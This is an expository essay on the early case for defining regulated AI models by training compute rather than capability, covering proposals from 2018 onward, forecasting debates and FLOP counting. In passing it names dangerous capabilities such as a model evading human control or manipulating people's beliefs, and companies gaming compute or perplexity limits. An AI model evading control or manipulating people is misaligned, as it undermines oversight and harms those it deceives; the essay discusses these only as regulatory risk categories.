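# The early case for defining regulated AI models by training compute rather than by capability

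## What training compute is and who first proposed to regulate by it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute above which a legal rule applies to the model. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order containing a compute threshold. Pistillo and colleagues regard it as the first in actual use in their law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. President Trump has since revoked the order. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set theirs ten times as high, at 10^26.

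The main alternative is a capability-based definition, which covers a model because of what tests show it can do. The choice between the two is still open. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) accepts training compute as a workable stand-in but argues that a legal definition should ideally rest on capability. A fairly small group of researchers and company staff made the original case for compute, mostly in 2022 and 2023, and they had the same alternative available.

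Suppose a legislature wants developers to check whether their most powerful models could help someone build a biological weapon. It cannot impose the check only on "dangerous models", because the purpose of the check is to find out which models are dangerous. Imposing it on every AI model would burden university students and the makers of spam filters. So the law's drafters look for a proxy, a measurable quantity that they can use in place of how dangerous a model is.

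Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) borrowed a list of lawyers' criteria for legal definitions in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with twenty-four authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks. A definition should not be over-inclusive (covering cases that need no regulation) or under-inclusive (missing cases that need it). It should also be precise, intelligible to people without expert knowledge, easy to apply, and flexible enough to survive technical change. A definition based on a number of operations seems precise and easy to apply. Whether it also covers roughly the right models is a question about how AI works that careful drafting cannot settle.

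### The terms

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large mathematical function. The computer feeds a user's question through the function, which produces an answer. The answer depends on the function's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. BLOOM, an open-source language model from 2022, has 176 billion parameters. Heim and Anderljung (2022) noted in *Future of Compute Review*, a submission to the UK government from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, that BLOOM needs more than 350 gigabytes of memory just to run.

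Developers find good values for the parameters by training. They start from initial values and feed the model training data, which for a language model is mostly text. The model predicts the next word or piece of a word, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The whole process is called a training run. Google's run for its PaLM language model lasted more than 64 days on thousands of chips, and Heim and Anderljung estimate that the same run on rented machines would have cost $9 million to $23 million.

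Loss is the model's average error in predicting text, so lower is better. Researchers usually measure it on text kept out of the training data, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising. Capability is the ability to complete concrete tasks, such as passing a licensing exam or fixing a program. Regulators worry about what people can do with a model, but a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates compute, model size and data only to loss.

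Each small adjustment to the parameters takes a great many multiplications and additions. Computers usually perform these on floating-point numbers, so training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The abbreviation is confusing because writers use the similar FLOP/s or FLOPS for operations per second, which measures how fast a chip works. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. Operations per second would then be the car's speed.

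If a developer ran ten thousand chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip could perform 10^15 operations per second, the cluster would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations at full speed. Real clusters lose much of their time to moving data. If this one managed 40 per cent of full speed, the training run would use about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold and well under the Californian one. The developer could cross the Californian threshold by running the same cluster for most of a year or by tripling the number of chips.

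Heim and Anderljung point out that, for a given kind of model, total training compute grows in proportion to both the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Doubling both quadruples the total. The quality of the data does not affect it. Training on carefully chosen textbooks takes the same number of FLOP as training on the same quantity of junk, although the resulting models may differ a good deal.

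People agree more on the unit of training compute than on which computation to count. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers do post-training, in which they fine-tune the model on examples of particular tasks or use reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and the training process rewards the better ones. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. They write that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, not earlier test runs or later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act instead counts the computation for everything a developer does to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Neither approach includes inference compute, the computation used to run the finished model.

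The early texts also repeatedly use the terms "foundation model" and "frontier AI". A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues used "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon or evading human control. They chose "could" because they wanted some duties to apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They excluded narrow models, such as one that only designs toxic molecules. Such a model may be dangerous, but they thought more targeted laws should deal with it.

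### Six candidate tests

A legislature that wants to single out powerful models has at least six properties to choose from.

- Number of parameters: the developer can read it straight off the model, but it gives no indication of how long or on how much data the training went on.
- Training compute: it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data, and developers budget for it in advance.
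- Measured capability: it comes closest to the actual danger, but testers need a finished or half-finished model to measure it.
- Intended use: it suits a tool for sorting job applications or reading X-rays, and suits a foundation model badly, because other companies build it into products its developer never planned.
- Number of users: it tracks how many people a fault could affect, stays at zero until release, and misses the case of one malicious user.
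- Spending: it separates rich developers from poor ones, though a fixed sum buys more computation every year.

Legislators can combine training compute with other criteria. Before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that preceded SB 53, its sponsors had amended it to cover a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold but also lets the European Commission designate a model below it if that model proves as capable as those above. So the early argument was mostly about which property regulators should check first and use to decide most cases.

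### What the line was supposed to trigger

A threshold has no effect until someone attaches a duty to it, and the early writers proposed several different duties. Under a monitoring rule, the developer or the company renting out the chips only has to tell the government that a large training run is under way or has taken place. Under registration, the developer enters the model in an official list. Under licensing, the developer needs permission to train the model or to release it. A cap forbids training above the threshold, perhaps with exceptions. Pistillo and colleagues mention proposals for a top threshold above which only a multinational safety consortium could train models.

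Some of these duties tolerate error much better than others. If a monitoring rule covers a harmless model, the developer only has to fill in a form, whereas a cap would prevent anyone from building the model. A rough proxy could therefore be good enough for a reporting duty but much too rough for a ban, so an argument that compute is "good enough" is hard to assess without knowing which duty it would trigger. Some of the early texts were clear about the duty, others about the compute threshold, and only a few about both.

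### Forerunners, 2018 to 2021

The idea that governments could use computing power to govern AI is older than any proposed threshold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count Hwang among the first to point it out. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that computing power was starting to replace data in some fields. For example, a robot arm can practise on virtual objects in a simulation, and DeepMind's AlphaZero had just reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Where computing power can replace data, chips become the scarce input. Hwang argued that chips are easier to govern than software or data because their production is more centralised and easier to monitor.

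Hwang had in mind export controls, trade policy, support for domestic chip-making, and hardware standards, all of which act on chips. None of these policies separates regulated models from unregulated ones, and the proposal sets no threshold for training compute. Hwang also raised a doubt that later critics of thresholds would repeat: controlling chips might not remain an effective way to govern AI. Researchers were working on methods that learn from fewer examples, and a chip shortage would give them a reason to work harder on such methods.

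Two years later, interest had moved to accounting for compute. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues (2020) considered careful accounting of the compute developers use as one way for them to back up claims about how they work. An auditor who finds that a company has far more computing power than it reported for the audited project can ask what the rest was used for. But developers counted compute in different ways. Chips perform some operations on 8-bit numbers and others on 64-bit numbers, for example, and a simple tally counts these equally even though the 64-bit operations require more computing resources.

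Brundage and colleagues made a modest recommendation, that one or more AI companies should account in great detail for the computing power used in a single project and report on whether others could copy the method. They explicitly declined to recommend compulsory, uniformly comprehensive reporting, because accounting costs money, nobody could yet define success, and it was unclear who ought to see the results. One reason for optimism, they thought, was that a growing share of the world's computing takes place in a small number of very large data centres, whose owners could spread a good method quickly.

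*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Whittlestone at Cambridge and Clark at the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI, mainly its capabilities and impact. For example, officials could test how well commercial face recognition works on people of different skin colours, or track how fast scores rise on public benchmarks. The paper treats compute as one input among several, along with data, research networks and funding. A ministry could estimate the computation behind the results in research papers to learn which groups can afford large experiments and whether public grants are keeping pace.

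They did see a reason to watch inputs, which can sometimes give an earlier warning than test scores or released products. They also suggested a pilot project to track who controls the talent, data and computing power, so that policymakers would know which actors they might need to regulate. That comes fairly close to using compute to choose whom to regulate. But no duty in their proposal depends on passing a certain number of operations, and they preferred to look at capability rather than compute.

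Restricting access to compute first comes up in Heim's *Compute governance and conclusions* (2021), the governance part of a four-part series posted online. Heim argued that computing hardware can be governed because it takes up physical space, draws a lot of power and comes from a concentrated supply chain. The aim was to keep large amounts of computing power away from less cautious developers. Heim reported that AI governance researchers agreed on this goal more than on most others, but had not yet agreed on concrete policies. The proposal concerns who gets chips, and applying it would require a judgement about the developer's caution, not just a number from the training run as a threshold would.

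### From proxy to threshold, 2022 and 2023

Training compute started to matter for regulation in 2022, when the UK government held a consultation on supercomputers and the country's future computing needs. In their reply of 5 August, Heim and Anderljung argued that the amount of compute used to train a model would become "an increasingly useful metric" for deciding how much care its developers should take. They reasoned that AI models tend to perform better with more training compute, and that a system's performance is a useful indication of its potential impact, good and bad, so training compute is also an indication of impact. They considered using data as the metric instead, but set it aside because there was no agreed measure of data quality.

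They could cite scaling-law research to link compute to performance, and a record of rapid growth in which the compute behind notable systems doubled every six months and rose by a factor of 55 million in twelve years. Their only support for the link from performance to risk was a general argument that a more capable system has more uses, including bad ones. They wrote that in the coming decades compute "could become a particularly important factor" in the regulatory burdens on future systems.

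Their concrete proposal applied only to public money. If the UK set up a fund to give researchers computing power, larger grants should come with stricter review of how the researchers planned to handle risks. This is a tiered threshold, but researchers accept it as a condition of a subsidy, so it would not apply to a company that bought its own chips.

Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022) went further in the same consultation. In *Future of compute review*, a submission by authors from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Cambridge and Anthropic, they asked the government to consider how it could monitor and govern the use of compute in AI development generally, through a "tiered" approach indexed to compute. They chose compute over data, algorithms or talent because it is relatively easy to quantify and both its supply and its use are highly centralised. Under this approach, the level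 of state scrutiny would clearly depend on compute, and the first purpose would be monitoring, with further measures possible.

The government's review did not take this up, and several of the same people objected. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023) called the result a missed opportunity and set out the proposal in the form that became familiar. They argued that AI companies should have to report training runs above a "very high" threshold, and might later need a licence for them. The government could begin with a voluntary pilot. Firms that rent out very large amounts of computing power should check who their customers are, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.

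They gave no figure for the threshold, but they specified its purpose and its unit. They argued that a high threshold would let the state see the riskiest work while leaving everything else alone. They cited a blog post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for governments to have "insight about training runs above a certain scale". Altman's phrase covers only monitoring, whereas they also had licensing in mind.

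Few people were involved in these papers. Whittlestone contributed to texts from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and Heim, Anderljung and Avin each contributed to several. Clark and another co-author of the 2022 submission worked at the AI company Anthropic, and Sastry, a co-author of the 2023 response, worked at OpenAI. The papers are closer to successive drafts of one proposal, so their agreement is weak evidence that the idea had won wide support.

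The proponents also discussed other uses of compute and its drawbacks. An April 2023 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance* (2023), has separate parts on monitoring, restricting and subsidising compute. A conversation that June, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), included a part on the weaknesses of targeting compute. Calls to pause the development of frontier models were also circulating that year. Pistillo and colleagues class pause proposals among those that do not expressly call for a compute threshold but could use one to define which models they cover.

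In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed in *Governance of superintelligence* an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The Decoder reported that the company had already made this comparison at a US Senate hearing. The body would have power over any effort above "a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold", and could inspect systems, demand audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

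The parenthesis leaves open the choice between capability and compute, but the rest of the post leans towards capability. The three authors want to exempt companies and open-source projects working below "a significant capability threshold", and do not mention compute there. They bring it up again as a means of enforcement, since they thought that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making such a body workable. They also floated an agreed limit on how much AI capability at the frontier could grow each year, but did not explain how anyone would measure it.

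Anderljung and colleagues published the fullest version in July 2023. They asked for processes to set safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to show regulators what developers are doing, and some way of making developers comply. To enforce compliance, they considered letting a supervisory authority punish violations and requiring licences to release frontier models, and possibly to develop them. The same definition of frontier AI has to determine which models are subject to monitoring, registration and licensing.

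"Frontier AI Regulation" is much more tentative about its definition than later summaries of the debate might suggest. It defines "frontier" models by capability, as models that could have dangerous capabilities. It offers a very large amount of training compute as "an initial way" to find models that might qualify, with the expectation that regulators would refine the scope later, because good data and new algorithms can also produce leading performance. By its own account, its wording is too imprecise for a statute. An appendix compares several options, including a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but makes no definite recommendation. On the most cautious reading, the paper proposed compute as a starting point because nothing better was available.

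Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023) was devoted to the proposal to make cloud companies check their customers. Biden's executive order, issued at the end of that month, used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers had to report to the government. It also placed separate customer-checking duties on American cloud companies, with a preliminary compute threshold for those duties. Four US senators, Romney, Reed, Moran and King, proposed a framework that would have required a licence before deployment for models above a threshold, but licensing was not adopted. According to Sexton, the federal government still did not regulate the development of frontier models in May 2026.

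## Compute is known before training and capability is not

A developer about to start a large training run can say fairly exactly how many operations it will take. The developer cannot say with anything like the same confidence what the finished model will be able to do. Early proponents of compute thresholds rested much of their case on this difference. Anderljung and colleagues did not set the argument out step by step in their white paper, but the steps are all there:

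1. Some of the duties that regulators want to impose apply before or during training.
2. A developer can obey such a duty only if it knows in advance that the duty applies.
3. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model at least partly exists, and nobody can reliably predict them.
4. Developers decide in advance how much training compute a large run will use.
5. Training compute gives some indication of how likely a model is to be dangerous.
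6. Therefore training compute should decide which developers have these duties, at least to begin with.

Developers decide a model's parameter count and budget before training, as well as its compute, so this argument by itself favours any planned quantity over capability. Choosing compute in particular requires further arguments about how each quantity can be counted and checked.

A thief can copy a model from the developer's servers before its release, so a duty to secure the model has to start with the training run. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested that developers assess the risks before training, test the model more often during it, and make the start of training conditional on safety and security milestones. Heim and Koessler (2024) also use the example of security in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a later restatement of the argument. They write that a developer that expects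 to cross the threshold can protect the model against theft from the first day.

Duties that apply at release can depend on measured capability, because testers have a finished model by then. Anderljung and colleagues proposed four levels of risk for this stage, assigned by test results rather than compute. A developer could release a model at the lowest level without special restrictions, but should withhold one at the highest level and consider deleting it. Most of the argument for defining regulated models by compute would therefore not apply to a legislature that only wanted to control releases. Such a legislature would still have to specify who must run the tests, but it could decide that with a short, cheap screening test of finished models.

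The fourth step is probably the safest. Heim and Koessler note that a leading training run often takes tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars, so companies have a strong incentive to estimate the total compute beforehand, which they can do from the model's planned design and the amount of training data. Anderljung and colleagues add in a footnote that the final figure is certain only when the run ends. A developer that planned for 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then trained for a fifth longer would finish above 10^26, but most of the run would have taken place without the duties that apply above that threshold. A regulator could address this by asking developers to report any run planned to come close to the threshold.

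### Appendix A of the white paper

In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues added two requirements for a definition of frontier AI to the lawyers' general criteria. The definition should cover only models that there is good reason to believe have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and developers should be able to tell before training whether a planned model falls under it. These requirements are hard to meet together because the best evidence that a model is dangerous usually comes from testing it after training. Anderljung and colleagues suggested basing the definition on the development process (the data, algorithms and compute) instead of on features of the finished model.

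The authors then examined the parts of the definition. A regulator has to say which capabilities are dangerous enough to count. Experts could keep a list and revise it, but developers could not tell from the list which training runs it covers, and the authors worried that regulators would broaden it over time. A legislature could restrain regulators by naming factors to consider, such as the scale and probability of the harm, though the authors expected any estimate of these to be "exceedingly difficult and contentious". The regulator must also define "foundation model". One option is to define it by the breadth of the training data, so that a large scrape of the web would qualify and a set of weather records would not. The authors doubted that this idea was precise enough for a regulation.

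"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" lists options for predicting which training runs could produce a broadly capable and dangerous model, though its authors knew of no rigorous method. The simplest option is to treat any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. In mid-2023 that was perhaps more than anyone had used for a single model. The paper says this approach is simple and objective, developers can apply it before training, and it tends to pick out those who can afford to comply. But it notes that the same number of operations yields a more capable model as algorithms improve.

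None of those advantages concerns danger, which the authors linked to compute in a separate argument. Models trained with more compute have broader and deeper capabilities, which the authors took as good reason to think that more compute also makes dangerous capabilities more likely. The inference is sensible, but they had no cases to check it against because, in their view, no broadly capable model had yet shown dangerous capabilities.

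The paper later suggests using the same figure for a blanket exemption. Models trained with fewer than, say, 10^26 FLOP would be exempt, so that small and academic developers need not wonder whether the rules apply to them. This is a weaker rule than a trigger, which would regulate every model above the line, because the regulator could still apply some better test to the models that aren't exempt. The exemption is justified if smaller runs hardly ever produce dangerous models, but that claim needs rechecking as the field changes. As backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. An exemption fixed at the example figure would free those models.

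Sharing models opens another gap. One developer could publish a model trained with just under the threshold amount of compute for anyone to download, and a second could train it further until the total passed the threshold. The paper's possible remedy was a minimal set of rules on open release for models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount, which would in effect be a second, lower threshold.

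The appendix also describes an alternative to a fixed threshold. Regulators would presume that a model is safe if it is less capable than one already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. The rules would apply only to models expected to be more capable than the most capable ones shown to be safe. As more models passed, the covered group would shrink without anyone having to keep amending a number.

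It is hard to decide beforehand which of two models will be weaker. Suppose the model that passed used more compute and data than the planned one, but the planned one uses a new, more efficient algorithm. The regulator would have to judge whether the algorithm outweighs the rest, using information that is commercially sensitive and hard to interpret. So this option needs much the same forecast that the authors thought nobody could reliably make. It also assumes that testers can show a model to be safe, but the authors write elsewhere in the paper that a foundation model could excel at too many tasks for anyone to test them all.

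They concluded that "none of the approaches we describe here seem fully satisfying". They conceded that their working definition, which is based on potential capability, requires someone to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before anyone knows whether the rules apply. Some of them would have preferred to define frontier development instead as work that aims at new and broad capabilities. A regulator might apply this definition by covering any model that uses more training compute than the systems already deployed. A developer would then need to know only its own plans and the size of its competitors' models, which competitors do not always publish.

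### The case for capability

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Jon Ossoff told Sam Altman of OpenAI that any law would need to define what it regulated, and asked him for a first attempt. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman wanted to leave smaller companies, open-source models and researchers largely alone and to require an intensive kind of licence for systems above a threshold. He said the "easiest" way to set the threshold, though perhaps not the best, was by the amount of compute, and that it could move as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred capability thresholds, which he described as "harder to do, but I think more accurate".

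When pressed for examples, Altman gave two: a model that can persuade or manipulate people and influence what they do or believe, and a model that could help create new biological agents. The second is close to what the white paper describes. The first would be hard to write into a statute because, read literally, it already described the chatbots of 2023.

In this exchange Altman did not say whether a company would need the licence to train a model or to release it, and the argument about timing depends on which he meant. If the licence is for release, the company can test its model first and apply if the model crosses the threshold. If it is for training, the company must decide whether to apply before it has a model to test against a capability threshold. Altman's preference for a capability threshold does suit a duty as heavy as an intensive licence, for which a rough proxy such as compute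 is harder to justify.

Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, wanted the rules to apply to uses of AI rather than to models. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that this would be enough, because a person can ask the same tool for a joke or for help with a fraud. A developer of a general-purpose model knows even less in advance about its uses than about its capabilities.

In October 2023, Toner, of the think tank CSET, and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, published what they had learned from a summer of workshops on the same problem. Toner was also on OpenAI's board, and staff from OpenAI and Microsoft had given technical help. Toner and Fist noticed that people used "frontier AI" for two groups of models. One is the most advanced models at any given time. The other is every model above a certain level of risk, which will eventually include models far behind the most advanced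 ones.

Anderljung and colleagues had defined frontier AI by risk, since risk is the reason to regulate it. Toner and Fist sided with the white paper's dissenters and thought it more workable to define frontier AI as the moving edge. Not knowing what a planned model will be able to do would make a law about risk harder to apply, but under a law about the moving edge it would be the reason for governments to look at the model. Toner and Fist therefore wanted to start with a register where developers would report planned and completed models, and thought most heavier duties premature.

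Workshop participants favoured using compute, but cautiously. For a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability, so new capabilities are likely to appear first in the largest runs. But participants did not expect a pure compute threshold to work over the longer term. New methods may use compute differently, and strict duties would encourage developers to adjust their accounting to stay below the threshold, much as people in the United States split large payments to stay below a $10,000 reporting limit. Participants therefore considered other criteria alongside compute, including scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the money or energy used in development, and how much society had come to rely on the model.

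Toner and Fist left open how a regulator should combine the criteria. It could start with a narrow definition, such as a very high compute threshold, and use the other criteria to add models. Or it could start with a broad definition and let companies exempt themselves, as American copyright law does by making many online companies potentially liable but protecting those that take down infringing material. The broad definition works better for duties that apply during training. Under the narrow one, a developer whose model is covered because of a high benchmark score learns this only after training, too late to have protected the model from theft while it was being trained. Under the broad one, every developer the rules might cover knows this at the start, and test results can only exempt it. The drawback is that many harmless projects start out regulated.

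In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed using training compute as an "initial filter" to identify models that need closer scrutiny. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. Compute alone could trigger a few precautions earlier, provided the developer could drop any that proved unnecessary. Heim and Koessler found the same sequence in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to determine which online platforms must assess their risks.

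They also considered compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, and none of these correlations is perfect. They regarded capability as a better proxy but put capability tests second because they are harder to do and come later. So by 2024 two leading defenders of compute thresholds had accepted Altman's point about accuracy and were arguing about which test to apply first.

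### Whether anyone can foresee capability

The argument depends on capability being only partly predictable from compute. Compute would be useless as a proxy if it had no relation to capability, but if it predicted capability fully, a legislature could write its rule in terms of capability and developers could work out before training whether their models would be covered. Anderljung and colleagues took a position in between, holding that a model's overall performance, measured by loss, improves smoothly with more compute, parameters and data, while particular capabilities can improve quite suddenly.

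Developers were already using smaller training runs to forecast a large run's training statistics and some of its benchmark results, so that they could plan and budget for it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as an example of this "predictable scaling". The white paper, written with knowledge of that report, recommends such forecasts as a safety practice before training but does not treat them as reliable enough to settle whom the law covers.

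Early proponents of compute thresholds argued that capability was hard to predict before training, mainly because of emergent abilities. As language models grew, some went quite suddenly from failing at a task to doing it well. Examples included modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. On certain other tasks, larger models did worse until still larger ones did better. Forecasters competing for prizes had also underestimated how well several language models, including GPT-4, would do on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

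Critics replied that the sudden jumps were a "mirage" produced by the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is correct. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per digit it succeeds about one time in nine, and at 95 per cent about three times in five. The model's skill grows steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A researcher who had scored the digits separately would have expected that rise.

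Anderljung and colleagues answered that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since people care whether a self-driving car crashes and whether the answer to a sum is right. They also argued that a smooth measure helps a forecaster only if the forecaster picks the right one beforehand. A wrong answer in mathematics might count as nearly right because the number is close, or because the model made a single mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and these two ways of scoring can lead to different forecasts.

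The stronger of the two points is that the right measure is hard to pick in advance. The critics explained well why scores jump, but explaining a jump afterwards is easier than predicting it. The right measure is fairly obvious for ten-digit sums. It is much less obvious what counts as partial success at designing a pathogen, or which partial success comes shortly before full success. Still, this defence of using compute depends on how good forecasting is at the time. Companies will go on planning their compute, but they might one day learn to predict dangerous capabilities too.

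A finished model can turn out to be more capable than its developers expected. Users found that asking a language model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems. Others improved models by connecting them to calculators and search engines, or by fine-tuning them on new data. Under a capability-based definition, a model could fall outside the rules at release and inside them six months later because someone had found a better way to prompt it. Its training compute would be the same on both dates. Compute is therefore a more stable basis for a rule, but it doesn't reflect this kind of improvement.

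### Forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Forecasting has since improved, at least for benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues asked what score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pre-training compute after the usual post-training. They used results on six benchmarks from about 5,000 existing model versions and 2,000 they tested themselves. For each level of compute, they estimated the score that only 2 per cent of models exceed and treated it as the attainable limit. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit was 83 per cent on an instruction-following test and 54 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems.

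They then checked whether a limit fitted to one period's models held for the next period's. It held on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of new models at or below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. The mathematics limit kept rising. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated limit for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end.

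These results show that some capabilities can be predicted, but they do little to weaken the narrower claim that new and dangerous capabilities in the largest models cannot be. Zhang and colleagues compared periods only over the range of compute that both covered, to avoid extrapolating, whereas a frontier developer may well be training a larger model than any before it. Most of the models were openly released, and the benchmarks cover areas such as general knowledge and reasoning, but not weapons. Compute also helped less than one might expect. The compute-based curve had an average calibration error of 2.2 per cent, against 3.6 per cent for a baseline that ignored compute and set a single limit for all models.

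The forecast also starts from compute. A regulator who trusted it could choose a worrying score, find roughly how much compute a developer needs to reach it, and set the threshold there. Better forecasts of this kind would therefore strengthen the basis for compute thresholds, even though forecasting is raised as an argument against them.

Forecasts that extend a trend over time have a mixed record. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The change came in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Extending the earlier trend would have produced forecasts that were too low. In 2026, a straight line through the scores of earlier Anthropic models came within about one point of Claude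 Opus 4.7's score on a similar index, according to a company statement quoted in the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two*. But another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, had just made the jump that the post's title refers to.

Pretraining loss itself has departed from its earlier trend. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI may still have predicted each model's loss well, since a company can make small test runs before each large one. A regulator relying on the published trend alone would have been badly wrong.

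Particular capabilities seem hard to foresee even from inside an AI company. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay released with the data, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that companies should track and compare perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once loss falls into a certain range, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki also thinks that companies may not be testing for them yet. Pachocki can see OpenAI's own measurements, yet takes nearly the same position as the 2023 white paper.

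Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for the argument than better forecasting is. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that Anthropic can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but that loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so a forecast based on pre-training alone would have rated the two models equal. Developers can also budget compute for reinforcement learning in advance, so they still know their total before they start, but that total is a weaker guide to capability than it would be if all compute were equally productive.

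Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. A law could also use loss, which is closer to capability than compute is and which a developer can predict before training from the planned compute. But loss is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per piece and makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit.

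Companies could also game a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development. They suggest a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. That model would presumably do badly at predicting ordinary text, so it would look weaker than it was. Counting operations avoids both problems, provided companies and regulators can agree on which operations to count.

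## Compute can be counted and cheaply checked

A developer who knows a model's size and how much data it was trained on can calculate its training compute with simple arithmetic. Developers can then compare the figures for different models without judging whether the models are dangerous. This made compute appealing to people who draft laws.

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", a term close in meaning to "foundation models". It defines them as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A company would struggle to apply that definition to its own product. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore interpret the Act using a test that includes a compute threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training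 took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

The European Commission decided that a list of required capabilities would be unworkable because these models vary so much in what they can do. It wanted a test that was simple to apply, since many companies would need it just to find out whether the law covered them. Compute also combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure, so one threshold could replace two. The Commission's reference list includes a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and one with only 600 million that falls above it, at 1.3 × 10^23. The smaller model used more compute because it was trained on about eleven times as much text.

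Officials still had to use judgement in choosing the threshold. They raised it after a public consultation, having decided that several small research models on their original list were not the kind the Act was about. They also allowed exceptions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech would exceed the threshold if its training took 10^24 FLOP, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose.

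### Counting from the model

Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. For each training token, the computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction. Every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how to reduce the error. For each parameter it does two further calculations of the same size. One finds how the error depends on the parameter itself, and the other finds how the error depends on the value that the parameter acted on, which the software needs for the layer before. That adds four operations and brings the total to six:

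training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. That would be about three times the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, and about a thirtieth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable.

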